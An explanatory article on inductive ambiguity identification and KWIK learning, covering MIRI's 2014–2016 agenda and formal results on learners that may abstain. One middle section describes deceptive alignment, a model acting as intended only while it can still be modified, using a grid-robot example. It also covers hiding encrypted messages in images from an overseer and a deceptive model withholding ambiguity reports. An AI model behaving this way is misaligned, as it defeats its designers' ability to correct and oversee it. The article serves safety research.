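# Inductive ambiguity identification, KWIK learning and the problem of deceptive hypotheses

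## The 2014–2016 proposal and the concepts it uses

Inductive ambiguity identification is the AI safety research problem of building a learning system that recognises when its training data leave a question open and then asks a human instead of guessing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI, set out the problem between 2014 and 2016. They pointed to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning as a formal model. This is a framework from theoretical computer science in which a learner may answer "I don't know". A later concern in AI safety, which is a harder test of the idea, is that a trained model might give the intended answers wherever its designers check it and pursue some other goal elsewhere. A learner built to notice open questions might or might not notice this.

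### The tank story and the basic terms

The usual illustration is a story in which an army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Researchers train the network on labelled pictures, and it does very well, even on pictures from the same batch that they kept out of training. But it fails on new photographs. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the pictures of empty forest on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

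The story probably never happened and is best read as a parable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, shows that they contradict one another. In some the network separates American tanks from Soviet ones, in others real tanks from plywood ones, and it relies variously on the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The most likely origin is a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Classifiers can make this kind of mistake, however. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), the fullest statement of the proposal, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a case that the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them about from his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to sort insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Staff had prepared the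 slides for different insects on different days, the size of the bubbles in the slides varied with the day, and the classifier was using the bubbles to tell the insects apart.

A stripped-down version of the tank story is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose that a picture has only two features: it shows a tank-shaped object or it does not, and it is bright or dim. That makes four kinds of picture. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps every input to an output, here every kind of picture to "yes" or "no". The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses that the learner is able to consider. If it admits every rule of this form, the class has 2⁴ = 16 members. The training data settle two of the four kinds (bright with a tank is "yes", dim without one is "no"), and four of the sixteen rules fit them:

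| Hypothesis | Tank, bright (in the data) | No tank, dim (in the data) | Tank, dim (new) | No tank, bright (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a tank" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "The picture is bright" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Both" | yes | no | no | no |
| "Either" | yes | no | yes | yes |

These four make up the *version space* V, the set of hypotheses h in a class H that fit every label seen so far, so that h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ). *Inductive ambiguity* occurs when V contains two hypotheses h and h′ that disagree about a new input x, so that h(x) ≠ h′(x). A tank under cloud is such an input, since two of the four rules give "yes" and two give "no". A learner that identifies ambiguity outputs the symbol *⊥*, read "I don't know", instead of picking the simplest rule, and a human supplies the label. The label "yes" removes two rules. Asking about a bright picture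 of empty forest then leaves only "there is a tank".

The procedure assumes *realizability*, which means that the correct hypothesis is in the hypothesis class. This assumption fails if the enemy sets out plywood decoys and the army cares only about real tanks. None of the sixteen rules separates a decoy from a tank, because the description of a picture does not include the difference. After its two questions the learner has one hypothesis left. With no other hypothesis to disagree with it, the learner will label every decoy "yes" and never output ⊥.

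Real labels are often noisy, and real hypotheses often give probabilities. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, adapts the definition to allow for this. The learner keeps the models that have done well so far and treats an input as ambiguous when their predictions for it differ by more than some tolerance ε. A hypothesis can also be much larger than a rule about brightness. A whole trained neural network counts as one because it maps inputs to outputs, and much of the later argument depends on hypotheses of that size.

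### How the problem arose from value learning

MIRI's researchers came to this problem by asking how a very capable AI system could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, observe that nobody can write a rule by hand for recognising cats in images, yet a system can learn one from labelled examples. Perhaps a system could learn human intentions in the same way, from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. However, a training set might mark many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad, but contain no animatronic figures labelled "bad" because nobody thought to include them. The simplest generalisation could then be that human-shaped things displaying happiness are good, and a system that acted on this might fill the world with cheap animatronic figures.

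Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a value learner must find the dimensions along which its training set gives no information and ask its operators about them. They call the technical problem of finding these dimensions, given a training set and a model of the world, "ambiguity identification". They say a good question would resemble the earlier training examples but differ from them along one of these dimensions, as a picture of a tank under cloud does.

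Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why designers cannot fill the gaps themselves. A training set that covers every relevant dimension they can think of may still miss others, and some omissions will be of things too obvious for a human to mention. Soares also warns that a system could spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether the human-shaped things need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. All three questions concern gaps in the data, but only the last one matters, and the definition of ambiguity alone does not distinguish it from the others. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a compact criterion for which ambiguities matter. He adds that a system with a good enough model of humans might already be able to infer that they care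 more about brains than about wind, in which case the hard part would be designing it to use that knowledge correctly.

"Inductive ambiguity" has its own page on Arbital, a wiki to which several people in this circle contributed. On that page, *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Yudkowsky (2015) distinguishes the problem from the older one of learning a concept with as few questions as possible. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a classifier is likely to find it first. A conventional question-asking learner might then show the user random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness to find exactly where the boundary lies. The user would label them all "not tanks". The learner would conclude that only very sunny pictures count as tanks, and would have learned the wrong concept more precisely. Yudkowsky wants a learner that detects that the person who chose the examples could have meant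 more than one thing.

In the table's terms, such a learner goes wrong because it considers only hypotheses of the form "brighter than some threshold", so it asks only about the threshold. Yudkowsky suggests ways to find the competing hypotheses it leaves out. One is to look for features that the positive examples share but the learned concept ignores. Another is to block the learned concept, train again, and see whether a substantially different concept also fits. He offers these as starting points and gives no algorithm or guarantee.

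### The 2016 agenda and the methods it found wanting

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a programme on systems that resemble present-day machine learning, with ambiguity detection first on a list of eight problems. It reused the tanks example with the weather reversed. MIRI acknowledged that statistics and machine learning had made progress, but it wanted realistic bounds, known before deployment, on how often a system will err and how often it will ask, which those fields had not provided.

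In the paper that followed that summer, Taylor and colleagues seek guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," because one small mistake in a safety-critical system can have catastrophic consequences. They also want methods that keep working as systems grow more capable, and they consider a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. The learner should question the user only when necessary, since one that asked about everything would satisfy the guarantee but be useless.

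They then review existing methods. A Bayesian classifier spreads probability over many settings of its parameters, which gives it a measure of its own uncertainty. Suppose one of its variables, L, represents how much the light level matters to the label. If tanks and sunshine always coincide in the data, L remains uncertain, and the classifier will automatically be unsure about a tank under cloud. If the designers left L out, the classifier cannot represent that doubt. Choosing the right variables is hard in practice, and so is updating the probability distribution without too much computation. According to the paper, ordinary neural networks do worse because they do not flag ambiguity by default and are often highly confident when they are wrong.

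Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a human should label, comes closer. An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and requests labels that will eliminate some of them, much as in the table. But Taylor and colleagues find that its guarantees usually require either a very simple hypothesis class or that the examples met in use be independent draws from a distribution the learner could sample during training. The second assumption fails as soon as the world reacts to the system. If the Soviets learn that the classifier is in service and start disguising their tanks as American ones, the new pictures no longer resemble the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. The same happens to spam filters when spammers reword their messages.

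Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels and guarantees that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 95%. An ambiguous picture gets a set containing both labels, so the ambiguity shows in the output. The guarantee requires an assumption about the order of the data that is only slightly weaker than independent draws from a fixed distribution. It is also unsuitable for this purpose, because at 95% a system that makes a million decisions may leave out the true label in 50,000 of them, and Taylor and colleagues are concerned with settings in which even one error could be too many.

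The remaining approach is KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner predicts only when its remaining plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise outputs ⊥, and the theory covers algorithms that provably output ⊥ only a limited number of times. The inputs need not be independent draws. Under the right conditions, the learner makes no critical errors, which is the form of guarantee sought in the agenda.

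Taylor and colleagues admit two weaknesses in the KWIK approach. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few dimensions. The guarantees also need realizability, which is a strong assumption for a system that operates in the real world. According to the MIRI talk, the actual universe will not be in the learner's hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner.

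Reducing one of the two weaknesses makes the other worse. A wider class of rules makes realizability more credible, but the learner may have to ask more questions. In the tank example, the designers can deal with plywood decoys by adding a third yes-or-no feature, such as a metal detector's reading, so that the class includes the correct rule, "tank-shaped and metal". There are then eight kinds of picture and 2⁸ = 256 rules. The original data settle only two of the eight kinds, so a learner that admits every rule may have to ask about the other six. With twenty features, there are about a million kinds of picture, and it may have to ask about nearly all of them.

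The paper looks at ways to loosen the second requirement. One existing variant of KWIK tolerates some failures of realizability, but even for linear rules the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The talk describes another approach that MIRI was then working on. Let P be an unknown "true" probability distribution over labellings of the inputs, and let Q be the distribution the system starts with. Q can differ from P as long as it contains a "grain of truth". This means there is a constant k such that Q gives every labelling f at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it, or Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k. Initial results suggested that under this condition a learner could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings. Jessica Taylor, who gave the talk, and Ryan Carey posted further results on a research forum.

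MIRI did not expect the method to be enough, even with these problems solved. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the paper, describes ambiguity identification as one way to decide when a largely autonomous system should stop and consult its operators, but calls it "probably too mild a restriction on its own". The system would consult them when its experience gives it no information about some fact or value that it is trying to learn. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should notice that its training leaves open whether cats are food, and ask.

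### Deceptive alignment

In all of the agenda's examples, the data fit two rules and the system has learned the wrong one. Three years later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a failure that looks the same during training but has a different cause.

They consider a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training selects a model for its performance on the designers' chosen measure, the base objective, but the model's internal objective may be a different one that happened to produce good performance. In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and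 red objects, the agent may then head for the red objects. The ambiguity is the same as in the "bright picture" example, but here it affects which goal the system pursues.

Deceptive alignment occurs when the model has learned what the base objective is but pursues it only as a means to a different objective of its own. If a poor score would lead to the model's modification, and modification would replace its current objective, then scoring well serves the current objective for the time being. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next parameter update. The model must be able to represent that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and represent at least roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

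They work through a toy case on a grid of nine squares. The designers want a robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the designers can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and B in the rest, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows these facts and plans across all five episodes does better by its own objective if it behaves as intended only while the designers can still change it.

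The tank classifier and the robot on the grid differ in what triggers the error. A network that has learned "bright picture" gets a cloudy tank wrong in the laboratory as well as in the field, so anyone who thinks to show it one will find the fault. The robot faces the same board and the same two corners in its second and third episodes, and the difference is whether its behaviour can still lead to its modification. The two failures also differ in what the model contains. Nothing in the brightness rule corresponds to tanks, whereas a deceptively aligned model has to represent the intended behaviour well enough to produce it on demand. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between internalising the base objective and modelling it. In the second case, information about what the designers intend may enter the model's knowledge without changing its objective. More training data of the usual sort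 could then improve the model's picture of the intended behaviour but leave its goal the same.

An *honest hypothesis* gives the intended answer on every input, including inputs no one checks. A *deceptive hypothesis* gives the intended answers where it predicts they will be checked, and gives different answers elsewhere to pursue another goal. The input or condition that makes it switch is its *trigger*, which in the grid example is the end of training.

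### How far the agenda had deception in view

Soares and Fallenstein, who proposed ambiguity identification, also discussed deception, but mainly in their report's discussion of tolerance for human error and its general case for value learning. They expected very capable systems to have incentives, by default, to manipulate and deceive their operators. They doubted that penalties would help, since a system could keep to the letter of any definition of "deception" and still resist correction. They also argued that a system clever enough to work out what its designers intend need not act on it, just as people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraceptives. This is close to the later distinction between modelling an objective and internalising it. The report's statement of the ambiguity identification problem describes dimensions that a data set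 neglects and does not mention incentives.

Taylor and colleagues make a similar division in their 2016 paper. In the introduction, they warn that if programmers would repair any fault they discovered in an objective function, a learner that knows this has an incentive to hide the fault. This is most of the reasoning behind deceptive alignment, though they assume that programmers misspecified the objective, not that training produced the faulty objective by itself. They return to deception under *informed oversight*, the problem of training a system so that its overseer can judge its work accurately, which they say concerns systems that are "complex and potentially deceptive".

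Taylor and colleagues' examples under that heading are of work that is easier to fake than to check. A system that writes novels can plagiarise one and disguise the copying. A system that draws cats can hide an encrypted message in the least significant bits of the image, and an overseer without the key has no effective way to tell that image from one without a message. Arbital's *Informed oversight* adds a Sudoku puzzle. A weaker agent solves it and gives part of the solution to a stronger overseer, which can find solutions of its own but still cannot tell whether that part belongs to a valid solution. One proposed remedy is to train the system to output a report with each action, such as a list of the works a story draws on. Taylor and colleagues do not know what form such reports should take in general, since a format that exposes plagiarism may miss a kind of cheating that nobody foresaw.

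The section on ambiguity has no counterpart to any of this. The only adversaries in it, the disguised tanks and the spammers, are outside the system. The hypotheses are passive rules, and a wrong one survives because no label has yet contradicted it. The section also assumes that the human can supply the correct label when the learner asks, which the examples of informed oversight call into doubt. The 2016 agenda thus listed deception and ambiguity as separate problems, in the hope that solutions to several of its problems would work in combination. It did not propose ambiguity identification as a way to catch deceptive models.

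Paul Christiano, whose ideas had helped to seed the 2016 agenda, came nearest to joining the two in a short comment on the Arbital page. He wrote that a moderately sophisticated system should be able to infer what is going on in a case like the tanks, for instance by predicting what a human would say if shown two rival classifications of a new image. The question therefore seemed to him to be "about motivation rather than inductive capability". One reply under Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* objects that a system still learning by induction what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot treat that as settled when it meets another induction. A further comment agrees and adds that earlier, easier inferences can guide later ones if designers think hard about how far to trust the lowest levels. The objection is strong for a system that builds its concepts from nothing. It is weaker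 for the large language models of the 2020s, which learn a great deal about people before anyone trains them to follow instructions. For these models, Christiano's remark looks like the better guide to where the difficulty lies.

Whether a system that reports ambiguity could report a deceptive model, if it could at all, may depend on where in the system the deception is. A deceptive hypothesis could be one of several that a trustworthy procedure compares. If an honest hypothesis is also in the version space and the two disagree about an input, a KWIK learner outputs ⊥ for that input, whether the cause is a confusion about brightness or a hidden goal. Alternatively, the deceptive model could be the system that decides when to ask. Its reports of ambiguity would then be outputs like any others, and it would have reason to withhold those that revealed its deception.

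## Proofs about learners that may answer "I don't know"

The formal results about learners that may answer ⊥ mostly concern the first of these arrangements, in which a fixed algorithm works as written and compares hypotheses that are just functions from inputs to outputs. The theorems establish how many questions the algorithm needs and when its answers are right.

### The KWIK protocol

KWIK learning grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's choices determine what data it collects. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) begins with an agent that has to find the lowest-cost of three routes. Each stretch of road has a known list of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent has to learn the weights. On its first trip it takes the middle route and finds that a stretch marked [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and a stretch marked [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression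 could estimate the weights as [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations. With those weights the middle route costs 13 and the other two cost 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route. With the true weights, [1, 2, 0], the top route costs only 12, but the agent never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data already determine. Since [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], a stretch with that marking must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, so the bottom route costs 14. But no combination of the observed stretches gives [0, 0, 1], which occurs on the top route. The cost of that stretch is still unknown, so the agent has a reason to explore it.

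The general protocol runs as follows.

1. The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H, a tolerance ε and a permitted probability of failure δ.
2. The environment picks a target h* from H. It does so as an adversary, meaning that the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible choice.
3. In each round the environment picks an input x, again as an adversary.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
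5. A prediction must satisfy |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε. A single violation makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The learner sees no label after a prediction.
6. After ⊥, the learner sees the label, possibly with noise. The number of ⊥ answers in a run must not exceed a limit B(ε, δ), the *KWIK bound*, which should ideally be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

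Li and colleagues add that the limit on ⊥ answers should hold even if h* lies outside H, but the predictions need not be accurate in that case. A KWIK learner with the wrong hypothesis class therefore still stops answering ⊥ eventually, with no guarantee that its later predictions are accurate. The tank classifier that labelled every plywood decoy "yes" was in this position.

KWIK differs from two older models of learning. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the learner receives a batch of labelled examples and must then predict well on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner has to predict every time. The total number of mistakes is bounded, but the last one may come at any time. KWIK also lets an adversary choose the inputs, but it requires every prediction the learner makes to be accurate.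 Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have answered ⊥. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can make the bound vastly larger.

### Enumeration and the bar fight

The simplest general KWIK algorithm is *enumeration*, which works for any finite hypothesis class H with noise-free labels. As in the tank example, the learner starts with a version space V equal to H. If every hypothesis in V agrees on an input, the learner predicts the label they agree on. Otherwise it answers ⊥, receives the true label, and deletes every hypothesis that the label contradicts.

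The learner never deletes the target h* from V, because h* is in H by assumption and matches every label. So when all the members of V agree, they agree with h*, and the prediction is correct. When the learner answers ⊥, at least two members disagree about x, so at least one is wrong, and the learner deletes it after seeing the label. V starts with |H| members and always keeps h*, so the learner can answer ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

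Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the group in the bar whether there will be a fight, but does not know who the instigator and peacemaker are. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six hypotheses, each written as instigator/peacemaker. Suppose the true one is C/B.

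| Group present | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Hypotheses that predict none | Learner's answer | True outcome | Version space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | all six | no fight | no fight | all six |
| A, B | A/C, B/C | A/B, B/A, C/A, C/B | ⊥ | no fight | A/B, B/A, C/A, C/B |
| A | A/B | B/A, C/A, C/B | ⊥ | no fight | B/A, C/A, C/B |
| B | B/A | C/A, C/B | ⊥ | no fight | C/A, C/B |
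| C | C/A, C/B | none | fight | fight | C/A, C/B |
| A, C | C/B | C/A | ⊥ | fight | C/B |

The learner answers the first question before it has any data, because a full bar always contains the peacemaker. It answers the fifth while two hypotheses remain, because C is the instigator in both. It answers ⊥ four times, one fewer than the bound of 6 − 1 = 5. No sequence of evenings can produce more than four, since any group on which the six hypotheses disagree divides them into two and four, so the outcome after the first ⊥ rules out at least two.

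The advantage of enumeration over plain memorising grows quickly with the number of patrons. An owner who recorded the outcome for each group might need labels for all 2ⁿ groups, which is over a million with 20 patrons. Enumeration needs at most 379 labels, because there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two parts. The saving comes entirely from the assumption that exactly one instigator and one peacemaker explain every fight.

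### Certain answers from an uncertain hypothesis

An infinite class can have a small KWIK bound. In the planar-distance problem of Li and colleagues, the inputs are points in a plane, and the correct output is the distance from the input to an unknown centre c. Suppose the learner answers ⊥ for the point (0, 0) and learns that the distance is 5, so the centre must lie on a circle of radius 5 around that point. The learner then answers ⊥ for (6, 0) and learns that this distance is also 5. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so two candidate centres remain.

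These candidates are mirror images across the horizontal line through the two inputs, so every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. For (10, 0), the distance is √65, about 8.06, whichever candidate is right, so the learner can output it with certainty. The point (3, 1) is off the line, at distance 3 from one candidate and 5 from the other, so the learner outputs ⊥ for the third time. The label then identifies the centre. Three ⊥ outputs always suffice in the plane, and d + 1 suffice in d dimensions.

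If the adversary chose only points on the line, the learner would meet every requirement of the protocol without ever finding the centre. KWIK guarantees the learner's answers, but it doesn't determine which hypothesis is true when the difference doesn't affect an answer. This is an advantage for a bar owner or a navigator, because learning more would require more labels without changing any answers. It becomes a problem if the surviving hypotheses include a deceptive one that agrees with the honest one on every input so far.

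The same rule works for whole learners as well as single hypotheses. The union algorithm of Li and colleagues runs several KWIK learners, each with its own hypothesis class, and answers only if all of them give the same prediction. In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance to an unknown point on a number line, and another that it is a straight-line function of the input. After the labels 2 ↦ 2 and 8 ↦ 4, the first assumption implies that the output for 1 is 3, and the second implies that it is 5/3. Because the learners disagree, the algorithm answers ⊥. It then receives the label, 3, and discards the second learner. Only one of the classes has to contain the true function, and the total number of ⊥ answers is at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds, plus one for each learner that a disagreement can eliminate.

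Learners must answer ⊥ more often when labels are noisy. To estimate the bias of a coin to within ε with failure probability δ, the learner answers ⊥ for the first (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses and averages the results. That is about 738 tosses for ε = δ = 0.05. A single label would be enough if it revealed the bias directly. For linear functions of d variables, the bound on the number of ⊥ answers rises from d without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴ with it.

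### What the ban on mistakes costs

Some rules that are easy to learn by trial and error are impractical to learn under KWIK. A *conjunction* is a rule such as "x₁ is on and x₄ is off", which gives "true" only if all its conditions hold. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can start with all 2n possible conditions on n variables and guess "false" whenever it is uncertain. It is then wrong only on true examples, and each mistake rules out the conditions that the example violates. The first mistake removes n conditions and each later one removes at least one more, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner cannot guess when it is uncertain, so it also has to ask about false examples, from which it learns very little. According to Li and colleagues, it may have to answer ⊥ as many as on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 variables, that is about a million questions,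 compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that can guess.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a starker case in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Each hypothesis in their class, called *singletons*, gives "+" for exactly one string of n bits and "−" for all others. A learner that says "−" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, after which it knows the exception. A KWIK learner may have to answer ⊥ for 2ⁿ − 1 strings, because each new string could be the exception until it sees which one is. Rules that differ only in a rare exception, such as deceptive hypotheses with a rare trigger, are thus the worst case for a learner that must never be wrong.

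The order of the inputs also matters. Sayedi and colleagues show that enumeration's bound of |H| − 1 is tight for intervals of the form [0, a], where a is a whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A learner that could choose its own inputs would find a in n steps by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. But the KWIK guarantee must hold for any sequence of inputs, including one where an adversary presents inputs on which only one remaining hypothesis differs from the rest.

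Balsubramani (2015) notes in the survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that enumeration can also require exponential memory to store every surviving hypothesis, a drawback it shares with active learning.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues study how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of ⊥ answers. With one mistake allowed and a million hypotheses, their learner compares the hypotheses' predictions on each input. If fewer than 1,000 hypotheses (the square root of a million) are in the minority, it predicts with the majority. Otherwise it answers ⊥. Each ⊥ removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can answer ⊥ at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake means the minority was right, which leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and ordinary enumeration then needs fewer than 1,000 further ⊥ answers. The total is below 2,000,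 compared with 999,999 if no mistake is allowed.

In general, a learner permitted k mistakes needs to answer ⊥ at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. For the same million hypotheses, the bound is 300 with two mistakes and about 126 with three. With 20 mistakes, the learner can always follow the majority and never answer ⊥, because each mistake at least halves the version space. The problem resembles a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only a few eggs may break. Each hypothesis corresponds to a floor, and k permitted mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs.

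This trade-off looks very favourable, but it depends on two features of the setting that matter for safety. The learner of Sayedi and colleagues sees the true label after every round, including those in which it made a prediction, so it learns of each mistake immediately. A KWIK learner gets no such correction because its predictions are supposed to be accurate already. The permitted mistakes also occur where only a small minority of the hypotheses is right. If the disaster lies in a rare exception, the learner has no guarantee on the input where it was most needed. The 2016 agenda asked for zero significant mistakes for this reason, and these results do not make that requirement easier to meet.

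### No correct hypothesis in the class

The proof for enumeration fails at its first step if h* is not in H. The learner can detect this if a label contradicts every remaining hypothesis and so empties the version space. But it receives a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree. If they all make the same mistake, a *shared error*, the learner gives the wrong answer and receives no label that could correct it.

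Li and colleagues left open the problem of adapting KWIK to cases where even the best hypothesis in the class differs from the truth. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, where the best hypothesis may have some nonzero error. They proved that a learner that is efficient in this *agnostic* sense still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, so KWIK can still be used for its main purpose. However, learning can become substantially slower even on simple problems. The exponential growth in labels that Taylor and colleagues reported for linear rules occurs in this setting.

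Another response is to stop requiring every answer to be correct and measure the learner's total loss instead. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) assigns a fixed loss c for abstaining and a loss of up to 1 for a wrong prediction. It compares the learner's total loss with that of the best of K experts, each of which has its own rule for when to predict and when to abstain. No expert has to be right. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(2(c² + 1)T log K), which is about 305 for 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.1. In this model the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains, whereas in KWIK abstaining is the only way to obtain one. The result needs far weaker assumptions than KWIK does, but it does not limit the error in any single answer, so a learner could stay within the bound and still make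 a few hundred serious errors.

### Unanimous prediction

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the version-space idea to language. Its system translates questions such as "area of Ohio" into database queries. The system learns from a fixed set of examples and answers "don't know" unless every mapping that fits them gives the same output. The paper's first proposition repeats the KWIK argument. If the true mapping is in the family that the system considers, every answer it gives is correct, even if an adversary chose the training questions. No other rule with this guarantee can answer more questions, because whenever two mappings that fit the examples give different outputs, either could be the true one.

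Khani and colleagues' main contribution is a way to check unanimity without listing the mappings. They represent a question as a count of its words and a mapping as a matrix that turns words into query terms. If the system has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting the examples, as the route-finding agent did with stretches of road. They then widen the family to all matrices of non-negative real numbers. The consistent matrices now form a convex set, and the test needs only two of them, one from the interior of the set and another drawn at random from a ball around the first.

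Two matrices are enough because, if they agree about an input, the whole infinite set agrees about it with probability 1. If any two consistent matrices disagree about an input, those that agree with the first chosen matrix form a slice of lower dimension, like a line in a square. A random draw has probability zero of landing on that slice. The guarantee depends on the set being convex and on the random draw covering all its dimensions. Two neural networks trained from different random starting points satisfy neither condition, and there is no comparable proof for their agreement.

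Widening the family also made realizability easier to satisfy. It could not introduce a wrong answer, because more mappings then had to agree before the system answered, but it left more questions unanswered. On artificial data, every version was right whenever it answered, and the versions with wider families answered fewer questions. Khani and colleagues also show how to keep the guarantee when an adversary has corrupted a limited number of training outputs. The system then keeps every mapping that makes no more than that number of errors on the training data, and answers less often.

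On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, the true mapping was not in the family, but the system still made no mistakes. It recovered the right query terms for 70% of the questions and the full query for 59%. This result is encouraging because it shows that realizability can fail without causing errors, but it comes from one dataset, and the proposition does not explain it.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

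KWIK treats every error as equally fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a model in which errors carry different risks. In each of T rounds, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

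Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which lets the agent apply what it learns at one input to another. Let π(x) be the mentor's action at input x. Taking the action π(x′) at x instead of π(x) changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. This means that what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

Even with this assumption, the first theorem is negative. If an agent's number of questions grows more slowly than T, so that the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. For any such agent, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This remains true when the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and even when the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

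The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections and decides independently for each section which of two actions is safe, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and that L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about 450,000. Local generalization keeps the average risk of a wrong guess to 1 in 40,000, but the risks accumulate, and the agent survives them all with probability about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with probability at least e^(−1/2), about 61%.

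That construction allows the mentor to follow any pattern at all. The positive theorems restrict the pattern. They assume local generalization, and they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows, which is realizability in another form. The class must also satisfy one of two conditions:

- It has finite *VC dimension*, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible combination, and the inputs are *σ-smooth*. The second requirement means that the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input, and that this distribution gives no region more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution.
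- It has finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of the same kind, and the adversary may choose the inputs freely.

Under either condition, the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor both tend to zero as T grows. The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class, asks the mentor at random intervals, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits how often the agent errs. To limit the harm from any one error, the agent also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take.

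The guarantee is therefore weaker than KWIK's in one respect, since the agent makes mistakes. It holds only because mistakes near familiar inputs do little harm. Plaut and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which is impossible even when inputs are σ-smooth and the class has finite VC dimension.

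### Environments with no way back

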